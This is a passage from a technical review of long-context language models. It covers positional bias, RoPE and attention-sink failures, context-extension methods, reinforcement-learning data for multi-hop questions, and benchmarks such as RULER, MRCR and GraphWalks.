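In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) look instead at what training rewards. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In the free recall task, the model has to output every noun in any order, so all positions matter equally. In the running span task, it has to output only the last one to seven nouns. In a combined condition, it has to do both tasks for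 each list.

Models trained only on free recall had near-perfect recall at every position, though they tended to begin with the first nouns. Models trained only on running span favored the end of the list. Training on both tasks produced a U-shaped recall curve in the GPT-2 models, while the Llama model still recalled almost everything but began its answers from either end of the list. Salvatore and colleagues found similar patterns in a task closer to ordinary text prediction, where the model completes part of a sequence of symbols.

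Architecture still matters in this account. A recurrent network, which also reads in one direction, favored the start after free-recall training, while T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, treated all positions alike. Salvatore and colleagues link the preference for the start to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of a head's attention although they carry little meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the advantage of the start and lowered GPT-2's recall across the whole list, but had no significant effect on the running span task.

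The two accounts differ on what should happen when a model is trained to use all positions equally. Accuracy should still dip in the middle if the architecture limits retrieval, but not if training demands cause the dip. The free-recall result favors training demands, but a list of 64 nouns is very different from a long document such as a case file. A better test would train two identical models on long documents, one with questions spread evenly over all positions and one with mostly recent evidence, then measure both accuracy and gradients. Flat accuracy despite weak gradients in the middle would show that the gradients do not determine what a model can retrieve.

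Existing results suggest that training influences position bias. FILM-7B and Qwen2.5-7B became less sensitive to position after training with evidence in many places. The formula for ρ(x) depends only on relative position, so it predicts the same curve however full the context window is, but Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of placing evidence at the start disappeared in fuller windows. The architecture probably gives models an initial bias, and training then determines how much of it affects their answers.

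### Attention sinks and the limits of RoPE

Attention sinks may also explain why RoPE models fail beyond their training length. At those lengths, the slowest-rotating pairs of coordinates reach angles absent from training, but this alone doesn't explain what goes wrong in the attention layers. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism.

Softmax makes a head distribute all its attention even when no earlier token is useful, and a sink absorbs the surplus harmlessly. In Llama 3 8B, a head's keys form one tight cluster and its queries another, on roughly opposite sides of the origin, so most scores are negative. The first token acts as the sink because its key is very short, which puts its score near zero, above most others. When a relevant key scores higher, attention shifts to it from the sink.

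Over long distances, RoPE spreads the two clusters until they overlap, and irrelevant keys begin to get high scores. Suppose the sink scores 0 and every other token scores −12. The sink gets 95 percent of the attention among 8,000 tokens and 84 percent among 32,000. If the other scores also rise to −6 at 32,000 tokens, the sink's share falls to about 1 percent, and the head mixes in a lot of irrelevant text.

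Wertheimer and colleagues prove that the clusters spread in an idealized case where all keys point in the same direction. They measure the spread by the stable rank, which is 1 when the vectors lie on a single line and reaches its maximum, *d*, when they extend equally in all directions. As the input grows without limit, RoPE multiplies the stable rank by at least 2 and at most *d*. In Llama 3, whose training length is about 8,000 tokens, the sink's share of attention was stable up to that length and then fell towards zero. When they left out the rotation, the share stayed roughly constant.

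Their remedy, RoPE-ID, rotates only half the coordinates, fast enough to complete at least two turns within the training length. The unrotated half keeps the clusters apart. The table shows RULER scores for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 4K-token sequences.

| Method | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RoPE | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| YaRN | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |
| RoPE-ID | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
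| RoPE-ID with temperature scaling | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |

RoPE-ID avoids the collapse, but at 16K nearly half of its best score depends on the temperature, which counters dilution. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sink, because RoPE-ID prevents unfamiliar rotation angles, and that could help even if sinks played no part.

Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe a problem that can occur even at familiar angles. A query about Edith Marlow should score higher with a key from Passage B than with one from the passage on Thomas Reddy. But RoPE changes both scores with distance, so the order can flip at some distances even though the words are the same. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. The opposite failure is positional insensitivity, where moving a key by one token changes its score too little for the head to distinguish neighboring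 positions.

Both failures depend on the fast pairs, whose combined effect on the score varies with distance much like random noise. If the slow pairs give Passage B a steady lead of 2 points, the order reverses at about 2 percent of distances when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and at about 16 percent when it has a standard deviation of 2. Weakening the fast pairs prevents these reversals but makes neighboring positions harder to distinguish. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison of scores cannot avoid both failures beyond some length.

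That length is not a maximum for the whole model, because the proof covers only one comparison in one head, and a model can use some heads for content and others for word order. The theory could explain the masked-filler results, since masking changes only the distance between the evidence and the question.

Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversal, while tasks with several similar keys were relatively more prone to insensitivity. Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs accordingly raised accuracy in 63 percent of settings for Qwen3-8B, by up to 20 points, and in 65 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, by up to 25 points. However, Wu and colleagues report the best of several adjustments for each setting, chosen on the same examples used to measure the gains, so some of these gains would appear by chance.

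### Several causes in one experiment

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these causes in 345-million-parameter models trained on 8K-token sequences. The paper varies the position encoding and the attention design separately. HoPE is a version of RoPE that keeps the fast rotations and removes the slow ones. HiLS and NSA are sparse designs that select a fixed number of text blocks for each query.

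The table shows percent accuracy on two RULER tasks: finding a single fact and following a chain of variable assignments. The second task is closer to multi-hop question answering.

| Attention and position encoding | Single fact, 8K | 32K | 512K | Chain, 8K | 32K | 512K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, HoPE | 100 | 75 | 0 | 54 | 5 | 0 |
| NSA, HoPE | 89 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| HiLS, HoPE | 100 | 100 | 99 | 73 | 67 | 52 |
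| HiLS, RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| HiLS, no position encoding | 99 | 44 | 0 | 77 | 6 | 0 |

Much of the failure with RoPE comes from rotation angles that the model did not see in training. Applying YaRN without retraining restored the HiLS model's single-fact score at 16K from 0 to 100, but brought its chain score only to 20.

The HiLS model without position encoding seems to have failed because it learned positions too specifically. As training went on, Hu and colleagues could read a token's absolute position from the model's internal vectors more accurately. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average score rose from 82.3 to 88.7 at 8K but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 at 128K.

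Dilution was clearest in full attention. As the input grew from 8K to 64K tokens, the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, rose from 4.44 to 7.07, roughly the change from attending equally to 85 tokens to attending equally to 1,180. Hu and colleagues countered dilution by enlarging the queries as the input grew, by about 14 percent at 32K. At that length, accuracy rose from 4 to 97 percent on a task with several similar facts, but only from 5 to 18 percent on chains. Dilution therefore seems to explain the loss of retrieval much better than the loss of chaining.

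NSA failed even though its attention stayed concentrated, often on the wrong text. At 64K, it ranked the block with the needed fact first in at least one layer for only 10 percent of single-fact questions, compared with 98 percent for HiLS. These models are very small, and 5 percent of their training examples resembled the test tasks, so the importance of each cause may differ in large models.

### How many layers several hops need

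A token can collect information from other tokens once per layer. To answer the Velmouth question without writing anything first, the last token could get the architect's name from Passage A in one layer and use it to find the town in Passage B in a later one. If the hops had to happen one after another, *k* hops would need at least *k* layers.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that a model can sometimes do much better by working out links in parallel. In the paper's task, the model finds the previous occurrence of a letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this *k* times. Every position can first find its own next link. In the following layer, each position copies the link of the position it points to, so its link now reaches two hops ahead. Further layers extend this to four hops, then eight.

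A transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can follow k hops, so 6 layers are enough for 16 hops. Small trained transformers matched this formula, with 4, 5 and 6 layers handling up to 4, 8 and 16 hops respectively. Sanford and colleagues prove that recurrent networks, and models using some forms of attention that take less compute, need about one layer per hop unless they are very large.

The shortcut also fails when a link depends on information that comes later. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study chains of functions in which most steps need both the previous result and an extra input from the end of the prompt. The function that the model must apply last comes first. Its tokens can see neither the earlier results nor the extra input, so they can't prepare their part in advance. A model with *L* layers cannot complete *L* such steps if

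H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here *H* is the number of heads per layer, *d* the length of their vectors, *p* the number of bits per value and *n* the input length. With *L* + 1 layers, even a small model can do it.

Multi-hop questions fall between these two tasks. If Passage A comes before Passage B, the model can connect the two mentions of Marlow while processing B's tokens, before it reaches the question. But only the question shows that the user wants her childhood town.

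Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that the proven limit would apply to Qwen2.5-7B only for inputs of about 10^(10^34) tokens, far longer than any used in practice. The model's 28 layers are also many more than two to four hops should require. However, training may not teach models to use those layers for chaining. Earlier research reviewed in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found no evidence that models combine partial results in their later layers to answer multi-hop questions.

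### How written reasoning eases the limit

Written reasoning gives the model more sequential steps, because every new token passes through all the layers again. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can solve their *L*-step task if it writes out each result. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) explains more generally that a model of fixed depth can simulate any logic circuit of size *T* if it writes *T* steps.

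Kurtulush tested whether written reasoning helps in practice by having three models either answer immediately or reason first. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 39.9 to 93.8 percent on GSM8K, which requires several steps of arithmetic, but only from 82.0 to 84.4 percent on MMLU. Direct answers also became less accurate as problems required more steps, while accuracy with written reasoning hardly changed. These problems were short and did not require searching through a document.

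In a long document, extra reasoning steps help only if the model finds the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove that a generated token can pick up information from the evidence only in proportion to its attention to that evidence. In their tests on code and transactions, reasoning helped on short inputs, but the benefit nearly vanished on the longest ones. They conclude that generating more tokens is not enough and that the model also has to change how it forms attention queries.

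That conclusion is too strong for multi-hop questions, because each new token has its own query even when the model's weights stay fixed. A bridge name the model has written can therefore still lead it to the next passage. So written reasoning should help most when the first hop is easy to find and supplies the name needed for the second. If the model misses Passage A, it may never write that name.

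## Training experiments on extension methods and data

Comparing released models can't show how a longer context window affects multi-hop accuracy, because the models differ in too many other ways. Training experiments isolate this effect better by starting from one base model and changing one part of the process, such as the position encoding, the amount of long text or the training questions. Nearly all of these experiments use models with at most 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

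### Randomized YaRN

A model fine-tuned on short texts only ever practises with low position numbers. Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, keep the short texts but give their tokens positions from a longer range. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a text of, say, 8,000 tokens.
2. Draw 8,000 different position numbers at random from a larger range, such as 1 to 16,000, and sort them.
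3. Give each token the YaRN encoding of its number. The first five tokens might get positions 2, 3, 7, 8 and 11, so the words stay in order but the gaps vary.
4. Widen the range from one pass through the data to the next.

At test time the tokens get ordinary consecutive positions, again encoded with YaRN.

The main test was BABILong, which scatters the facts of a bAbI story through the text of books. Mehta and colleagues used questions that need three facts, such as where the football was before the garden, and picked stories in which the football enters the garden more than once. They fine-tuned on 4,000 examples of up to 8K tokens and tested on about 300 examples at each length. The models answered without written reasoning. The table gives exact-match accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

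| Method | No added text | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN without training | 19.7 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning without YaRN | 95.4 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning with YaRN | 87.2 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| Randomized YaRN | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

The untrained model got only about 20 percent right even with no book text, so its low score at 128K is weak evidence about the effect of length. It couldn't do the task until fine-tuning taught it how. The last two rows are more informative to compare, and they show random positions adding 16.7 points at 128K. The same comparison gives 9.5 points for Olmo3-7B and 5.9 for Qwen3-14B.

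Mehta and colleagues attribute the gain to training on position encodings that occur in longer inputs. That can't fully explain the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, because its sampled positions never exceeded 16K and the test went to 128K. The uneven gaps may matter more, since they keep the model from relying on exact distances between facts.

The gain was also on a task that the model had practised. On LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, random positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 39.7 to 41.2 percent, or about two questions out of 131. Olmo3-7B gained 4.4 points, or about six questions. In a third test, MRCR, the model must copy out a particular reply from a long conversation that contains several near-identical ones. The score at 64K to 128K tokens rose from 44.1 to 68.8 on 31 examples, but this task mostly tests finding the right passage.

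### Dropping the position encoding

In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared YaRN, applied without further training, with cropping, which keeps only the most recent tokens that fit in the original window. The two methods behaved almost identically, keeping perplexity steady on longer inputs but failing to retrieve facts from outside the original window.

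If a needle is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, a model whose input is cropped to its window should find it at most 50 percent of the time at twice the window length, 25 percent at four times and 12.5 percent at eight times. The needle scores for SmolLM, which has 360 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens, fit this pattern closely.

| Method | 2 times the window | 4 times | 8 times |
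|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-aware scaling, no training | 29.8 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| YaRN, no training | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| Position encoding dropped | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

Cropping would be even worse for multi-hop questions. If Passages A and B were at independent random places in the text, the cropped window would contain both 25 percent of the time when the text is twice as long as the window, and less than 2 percent of the time when it is eight times as long.

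Gelberg and colleagues trace the problem to the slow coordinate pairs. Any scaling method has to compress these pairs to keep their angles within the range seen in training, and attention heads that match words by content rely on them most. The compression changes the angle between two tokens most when they are far apart, so those heads attend to the wrong words at long range. Heads that attend to nearby positions use the fast pairs and hardly change. The cropping result may not hold for every model and formula, since Tian and colleagues' variant of YaRN recalled most facts in a 128K needle test without any training.

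The remedy, DroPE, removes the rotary encoding (RoPE) from every layer after the main training, then briefly continues training at the model's original length. Removing it earlier makes the model worse. In a 500-million-parameter model trained for 16,000 steps, perplexity was 21.72 with RoPE throughout, 21.73 with RoPE removed after 14,000 steps, and 23.77 with no RoPE at all. RoPE therefore seems to help a model learn, even if the finished model can do without it.

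DroPE improved multi-hop answers much less than needle scores. On MuSiQue questions from the LongBench test set, the small SmolLM scored 4.8 with YaRN and 7.9 with DroPE. Llama 2 7B scored 10.4 without extension, 7.7 with YaRN and 12.9 with DroPE. GPT-4o-mini can answer about the same share of MuSiQue questions without the passages, so scores this low are weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. They are also noisy. On inputs of 4K to 8K tokens, the small SmolLM did far better with YaRN (19.7) than with DroPE (6.1).

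The comparison gives DroPE an advantage because its models received at least 20 billion tokens of extra training, while the YaRN models received none. A developer with enough compute for that training could also use it to train a YaRN model. *Olmo Hybrid*, which trained both versions, also found that removing RoPE worked better at the longest lengths.

### What more long-context training buys

Developers disagree widely about how many tokens to use for long-context continued pretraining. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this training improves small models. They used LongPPL, which is perplexity computed only on tokens that depend on distant text. To find those tokens, they had Llama 3.1 8B predict every token of long government reports twice, once with the full document and once with only about 4,000 tokens of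 context. They kept the 1.4 percent of tokens that were easy to predict with the full document and much harder without it.

From models of up to 245 million parameters (not counting word embeddings), they fitted the formula

log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/D^β + B′/D′^β′ + C

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of short-context training tokens, *D′* the number of long-context ones, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fitted exponent β′ is about 0.225, so each doubling of long-context training shrinks the third term by about 14 percent. For a larger model with 1.22 billion total parameters, the fit implies that going from 8 to 99 billion tokens lowers LongPPL by about 12 percent, and that doubling again would lower it by another 2 to 3 percent. The formula predicted that model's LongPPL with an average error below 1 percent on the logarithmic scale.

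Lower perplexity led to better RULER scores on only some tasks. The table shows the 1.22-billion-parameter model's scores at 32K tokens early and late in the long-context stage.

| RULER task | After 4 billion tokens | After 99 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Find one key among many similar ones | 51.2 | 71.2 |
| Find all values of one key | 10.2 | 28.8 |
| Find the values of several keys | 18.8 | 45.0 |
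| Follow a chain of variables | near the floor | near the floor |
| Answer questions about passages | no steady trend | no steady trend |

The first three are needle tests. The last two are closer to multi-hop question answering, and neither improved reliably.

More training at 32K also improved retrieval after extension to 128K. Qiao and colleagues extended checkpoints from different points in the 32K stage, training each on another 2.1 billion tokens with a higher RoPE base. As the 32K training grew from 8 to 99 billion tokens, the score at 128K for finding one key among similar ones rose from 8 to 25, and the score for finding several keys from 27 to 36. Scores for following variable chains stayed very low, and question answering again showed no clear trend. Each score is based on only 100 examples.

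Long-context training may still help with multi-hop questions despite the flat scores, because a model this small may be unable to follow chains however long it trains. After instruction fine-tuning, the average over four benchmarks, some of which require several steps, rose with the long-context training budget, from 26.5 to 30.0 in the longest fine-tuning run.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, studied a much larger model, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token. They trained it on 200 billion tokens while extending its window from 32K to 64K. Its score on a standard needle test was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100 percent from 50 billion. Its score on RULER's question-answering tasks, which include HotpotQA questions, took longer to peak.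 Measured at 32K to 64K tokens after light fine-tuning of each checkpoint, that score rose from 68.7 before the extension to 79.4 after 100 billion tokens, so stopping when the needle score levelled off would have lost part of the gain.

Liang and colleagues conclude that such a model needs more than 150 billion tokens, because the perplexity of the needle answers kept falling up to that point. The question-answering scores support a figure of about 100 billion. These scores overstate single-attempt accuracy, because a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. Since RULER mixes HotpotQA with single-passage questions, the result does not show how much of the improvement was in joining facts.

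Both teams also tracked retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy words from the relevant passage into the answer. In Hunyuan, 24 of the 30 strongest heads were the same before and after the first 20 billion tokens, so long-context training mostly strengthened heads that already existed. Liang and colleagues recommend these heads as a progress indicator that takes little compute. In the smaller model, however, the heads' scores levelled off after about 25 billion tokens while RULER scores kept rising.

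### How KeyChain questions are built

Continued pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word. Reinforcement learning can reward it for answering correctly. The model writes several responses to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the most common version, the weight given to response *i* is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

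A model learns nothing from a question if its responses are all right or all wrong. Training sets therefore need questions that the model gets right some of the time, but few natural questions about long documents meet that condition.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LoongRL*, made such questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They started with 277,000 questions, had Qwen2.5-32B answer each one eight times, and kept the 72,000 it got right sometimes but not always. They then padded each context to about 16,000 tokens with documents from other questions.

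The last step hides the question. In the Velmouth example, the prompt would contain only a starting key, K1, and an instruction to find the question first. One document would contain the pair "K1: K2", another "K2: K3", and a third "K3: In which town did the architect of the Velmouth Library grow up?" Other chains in the same text lead to decoy questions. The actual keys are strings of 32 random characters, so the model can't guess the next one. After following the right chain, the model still has to answer the question from Passages A and B.

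A response receives a reward of 1 if its final answer contains the reference answer or appears within it, and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Harnwick", this rule accepts "Harnwick, England" without a second model as judge, though it would also accept "wick".

Wang and colleagues trained on 7,500 KeyChain questions, 7,500 ordinary multi-hop questions, about 1,000 needle tasks and 5,000 short mathematics problems. They began without the KeyChain questions, which were too hard for small models at first, and finished with the examples the model still got wrong at least some of the time. Multi-hop accuracy on long inputs rose by 23.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. The models also handled 128K tokens after training on inputs of about 16K.

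Wang and colleagues report that the trained models learned to plan, retrieve, reason and recheck. This fits the theory that written reasoning helps when each step supplies the name needed for the next search. But the accuracy gains come from training on the full mixture, which includes thousands of ordinary questions from the same three datasets, so some of the improvement probably comes from practice with that style of question.

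### A broader mix of training questions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, compared the LoongRL data with two alternatives, using the same base models and the same training method for all three. One alternative was the training set of QwenLong-L1, an earlier project, with 1,591 questions about long documents. The other was their own mixture of 14,069 examples. It has three parts:

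- Retrieval tasks, including some where the question and the evidence share no keywords.
- Tasks that combine evidence, such as working out from several biographies which player was youngest when winning a first championship. This part includes HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions and some KeyChain questions.
- Mathematics problems rewritten as stories, with the numbers scattered through a long document.

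The table shows the results on multi-hop tests. The first column pools HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with two other sets of questions about documents, NarrativeQA and Qasper. FRAMES has multi-hop questions about real documents, and GraphWalks tests whether models can follow links in an artificial graph.

| Model and training data | Five pooled sets | FRAMES | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|---|
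| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.6 | 77.6 | 48.7 |
| + QwenLong-L1 data | 63.8 | 78.3 | 49.4 |
| + LoongRL data | 66.8 | 82.4 | 48.7 |
| + New mixture | 68.3 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.9 | 74.8 | 42.3 |
| + QwenLong-L1 data | 63.7 | 71.4 | 39.3 |
| + LoongRL data | 66.5 | 80.2 | 41.4 |
| + New mixture | 68.8 | 77.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 66.5 | 79.4 | 66.0 |
| + QwenLong-L1 data | 68.9 | 81.6 | 68.9 |
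| + LoongRL data | 68.4 | 85.1 | 65.8 |
| + New mixture | 77.3 | 85.8 | 67.8 |

The new mixture gave the best score on the five pooled sets for every model, but it includes training questions from three of them. FRAMES is a fairer test because none of the three training sets draws on it. The new mixture and the LoongRL data nearly tied on FRAMES for two models, and the LoongRL data did better for Qwen3-8B. The new mixture's main advantage is in tests of broader document reasoning.

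GraphWalks scores hardly changed. This is surprising for the LoongRL data, since learning to follow chains of keys might be expected to help a model follow links in a graph. Reinforcement learning on documents seems to have taught these models a narrower skill than following links in general.

Xu and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on each part of the mixture separately, for 50 steps. On the pooled sets, the evidence-combining tasks gave the largest gain, 3.9 points, but mathematics gave 2.4. On FRAMES, the retrieval tasks raised the score by 2.4 points and the evidence-combining tasks by only 0.2. Better search may therefore explain much of the improvement on multi-hop questions, as it did in the experiments that moved the evidence.

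### Rewarding the choice of evidence

A reward for the answer alone gives the model little guidance about which passages to use. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, tracked whether a model listed the right passages during training and found that this ability soon stopped improving. They also prove an upper limit on the learning signal for selecting a needed passage *j*:

signal(j) ≤ p(j) · (1 − p(j)) · δ(j) · P(j)

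Here p(j) is the probability that the model selects the passage, δ(j) is the most the passage can add to the expected reward, and P(j) is the probability that the model has also selected the other evidence that makes the passage useful. Passage B, for example, is of little use to a model that has not found Passage A.

Suppose a model selects each needed passage independently with probability 0.1, and δ is 1. For a two-hop question, the limit is 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.009. For a four-hop question, the model must select all three other passages, so P(j) is 0.1³ = 0.001 and the limit falls to 0.1 · 0.9 · 0.001 = 0.00009. Longer chains are therefore much harder to learn from answers alone.

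Chen and colleagues have the model list the passages it will use before it answers, and they reward the list as well as the answer. The list reward depends on an F-score that weights recall more heavily than precision. In the Velmouth case, listing both gold passages and one distractor scores 0.91, while listing only Passage A scores 0.56. If the final answer is wrong, the model gets a tenth of the list reward, which discourages it from perfecting the list and neglecting the answer. The list reward adds a learning signal proportional to p(j) · (1 − p(j)), which is 0.09 in the example, however many hops the question has.

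With this method, Qwen2.5-14B-1M's average score on RULER's question-answering tasks rose from 73.2 to 88.9. Training used 46,000 questions that a language model wrote about books, scientific papers and code. The method requires gold evidence for every question, which developers rarely have for real documents.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, got large gains from answer rewards alone. Their average score fell from 57.6 to 56.3 when they added a second reward, based on a language model's judgment of whether the reasoning was coherent and used the retrieved information correctly. The two results are compatible because the judge had no gold evidence to check against, and all three base models had already been trained to reason at length, so they may have selected useful passages often enough to learn from answer rewards.

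### Costs on short inputs

Extension can reduce accuracy on short inputs, but these experiments suggest that the loss is usually small and sometimes avoidable. In the BABILong experiment, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 95.1 percent on inputs of up to 8K tokens after fine-tuning without YaRN, 90.5 percent with ordinary YaRN and 91.4 percent with random positions. Most of the loss therefore came from YaRN. For Qwen3-14B, random positions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points relative to ordinary YaRN, and for Olmo3-7B they made almost no difference.

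After retraining, dropping RoPE did no measurable harm on six short tests of science knowledge and common sense. The 360-million-parameter SmolLM averaged 53.1 before and 53.4 after, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version went from 60.3 to 60.6. The extra training may have offset a small drop from removing RoPE.

Several teams mix short material into long-context training so that models don't get worse at short inputs. A quarter of Hunyuan's long-context training data was short text, and Wang and colleagues included 5,000 mathematics problems for the same reason. They report that LoongRL preserved reasoning on short inputs.

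### Did any of these studies measure faithfulness?

Most of these studies scored only answers or perplexity. Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring faithfulness by checking whether the model listed the gold passages. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar measure for a model that keeps a set of evidence as it reasons: the share of gold passages in the final set, computed on 150 held-out multi-hop examples. Both measures can reveal a recognition failure behind a wrong answer. But they don't establish context faithfulness, because a model can list Passages A and B and then make a claim that neither passage supports.

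Xu and colleagues' results on HELMET show most directly that training can improve a model's answers without improving its citations. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for answering questions from retrieved passages rose from 67.0 to 72.6 at 32K tokens and from 63.0 to 73.1 at 128K. Its score on tasks that require citations fell from 35.0 to 33.3 at 32K and from 25.1 to 22.2 at 64K, and stayed at 7.7 at 128K.

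A model rewarded for listing Passages A and B could learn to list them and still answer "Harnwick" from memory. Measuring process faithfulness would therefore require a different test, such as changing the town in Passage B.

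## Benchmark results from 100,000 tokens upward

Few researchers can retrain the strongest models, so most public evidence about them comes from benchmarks that developers and testing firms run on finished models. Few of these tests resemble the Velmouth question. Some only require a model to find the right passage in a very long input. Others require it to follow links, make deductions or combine figures from several reports. A model can do very well on one kind of test and poorly on another.

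### Choosing among near-identical passages

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times. In an example from *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford University leaderboard (Mai and Attia, 2025), the user repeatedly asks for a riddle about cars, and at the end the model has to copy out the sixth riddle with the code "dejbsyVpvK" in front of it. The number of needles is the number of identical requests, so an eight-needle item contains eight texts of the same type on the same subject.

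A reply without the code scores 0. Otherwise, a program compares the reply with the correct text and gives it a score of

similarity = 2M / T

Here *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two texts. An exact copy scores 1. The wrong riddle still scores a little above 0, because any two riddles about cars share some characters. A model that found all eight texts but could not tell their order would choose the right one about an eighth of the time.

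OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on the eight-needle items of MRCR v2, the current version of the benchmark, with inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent with inputs of 512,000 to one million. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent on the same ranges, a drop of 17.7 points compared with Astra's 3.7.

These scores show that a model can pick out one passage among similar ones in a very long input. That matters for multi-hop questions because similar-looking distractors do more harm than neutral text. But an MRCR instruction describes the passage the model needs, as if the Velmouth question were "copy the sixth passage about Edith Marlow". The actual question doesn't mention Marlow, and MRCR never requires a model to find a bridge name before it can search for the next passage. The NoLiMa results showed that success at one kind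 of search doesn't establish success at another.

### Multi-hop questions among a thousand documents

RULER's tasks are more like the Velmouth question. There are 13 of them, of four types: retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering. In the tracing task, lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" are far apart in the input, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. One of the question-answering tasks uses HotpotQA questions and adds paragraphs from other questions until the input reaches the chosen length.

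Mai and Attia used this task for their leaderboard. In one item, the question is "Mick Carter is the landlord of a public house located at what address?" Document 170 describes Carter, a character in the British soap opera *EastEnders*, as landlord of the Queen Victoria. Document 252 gives the pub's address, 46 Albert Square. More than 1,300 other documents surround these two.

They ran 100 such questions on each of eleven models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, along with 100 padded SQuAD questions, which need only one passage, and 100 MRCR items. They set the limit at 128,000 tokens but counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so the limit was in effect 128,000 words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 170,000 ordinary tokens. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

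| Model | Context window | SQuAD | HotpotQA | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 88 | 70 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1M | 82 | 64 | 20.8 |
| Palmyra X5 | 1M | 78 | 57 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1M | 85 | 55 | 21.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10M | 68 | 47 | 17.1 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 300K | 59 | 37 | 9.9 |

All eleven models scored 14 to 30 points lower on HotpotQA than on SQuAD. Mai and Attia didn't run the same questions on short inputs, so the gap doesn't show how much the length lowered scores. Much of the gap probably exists at any length. When Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on padded HotpotQA questions at 4,000 tokens, it scored 71.2 percent, about the same as GPT-4.1 in Mai and Attia's test.

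The prompt required the models to give only the answer, which ruled out written reasoning and probably lowered the scores. But facts memorized in training may have raised them, since a model could name the most famous address in *EastEnders* without using either document. GPT-4o-mini answered 29 percent of HotpotQA questions without any passages, so Nova Pro's 37 percent is weak evidence that it used the text at all.

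MRCR scores predict multi-hop accuracy poorly. Palmyra X5 had the best MRCR score but trailed GPT-4.1 by 13 points on HotpotQA. Across the eleven models, the rank correlation between MRCR and HotpotQA is about 0.65, compared with about 0.84 between SQuAD and HotpotQA. Eleven models are too few for precise figures, and all of them scored low on MRCR, but skill at ordinary question answering seems to matter more than skill at MRCR. Window size was also a poor predictor, since Llama 4 Scout accepts ten times as much text as GPT-4.1 but scored 23 points lower.

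Mai and Attia found a rank correlation of 0.90 between their long-context leaderboard and Stanford's general leaderboard. The long-context tests may therefore largely measure general ability, though better models may also handle long inputs better.

### Following links in a graph

GraphWalks, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, fills the context window with a list of links between nodes. The nodes have meaningless names made of random digits and letters. Here is an invented example with shorter names:

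- a1 → b7
- c3 → e5
- a1 → d9
- b7 → c3
- d9 → c3

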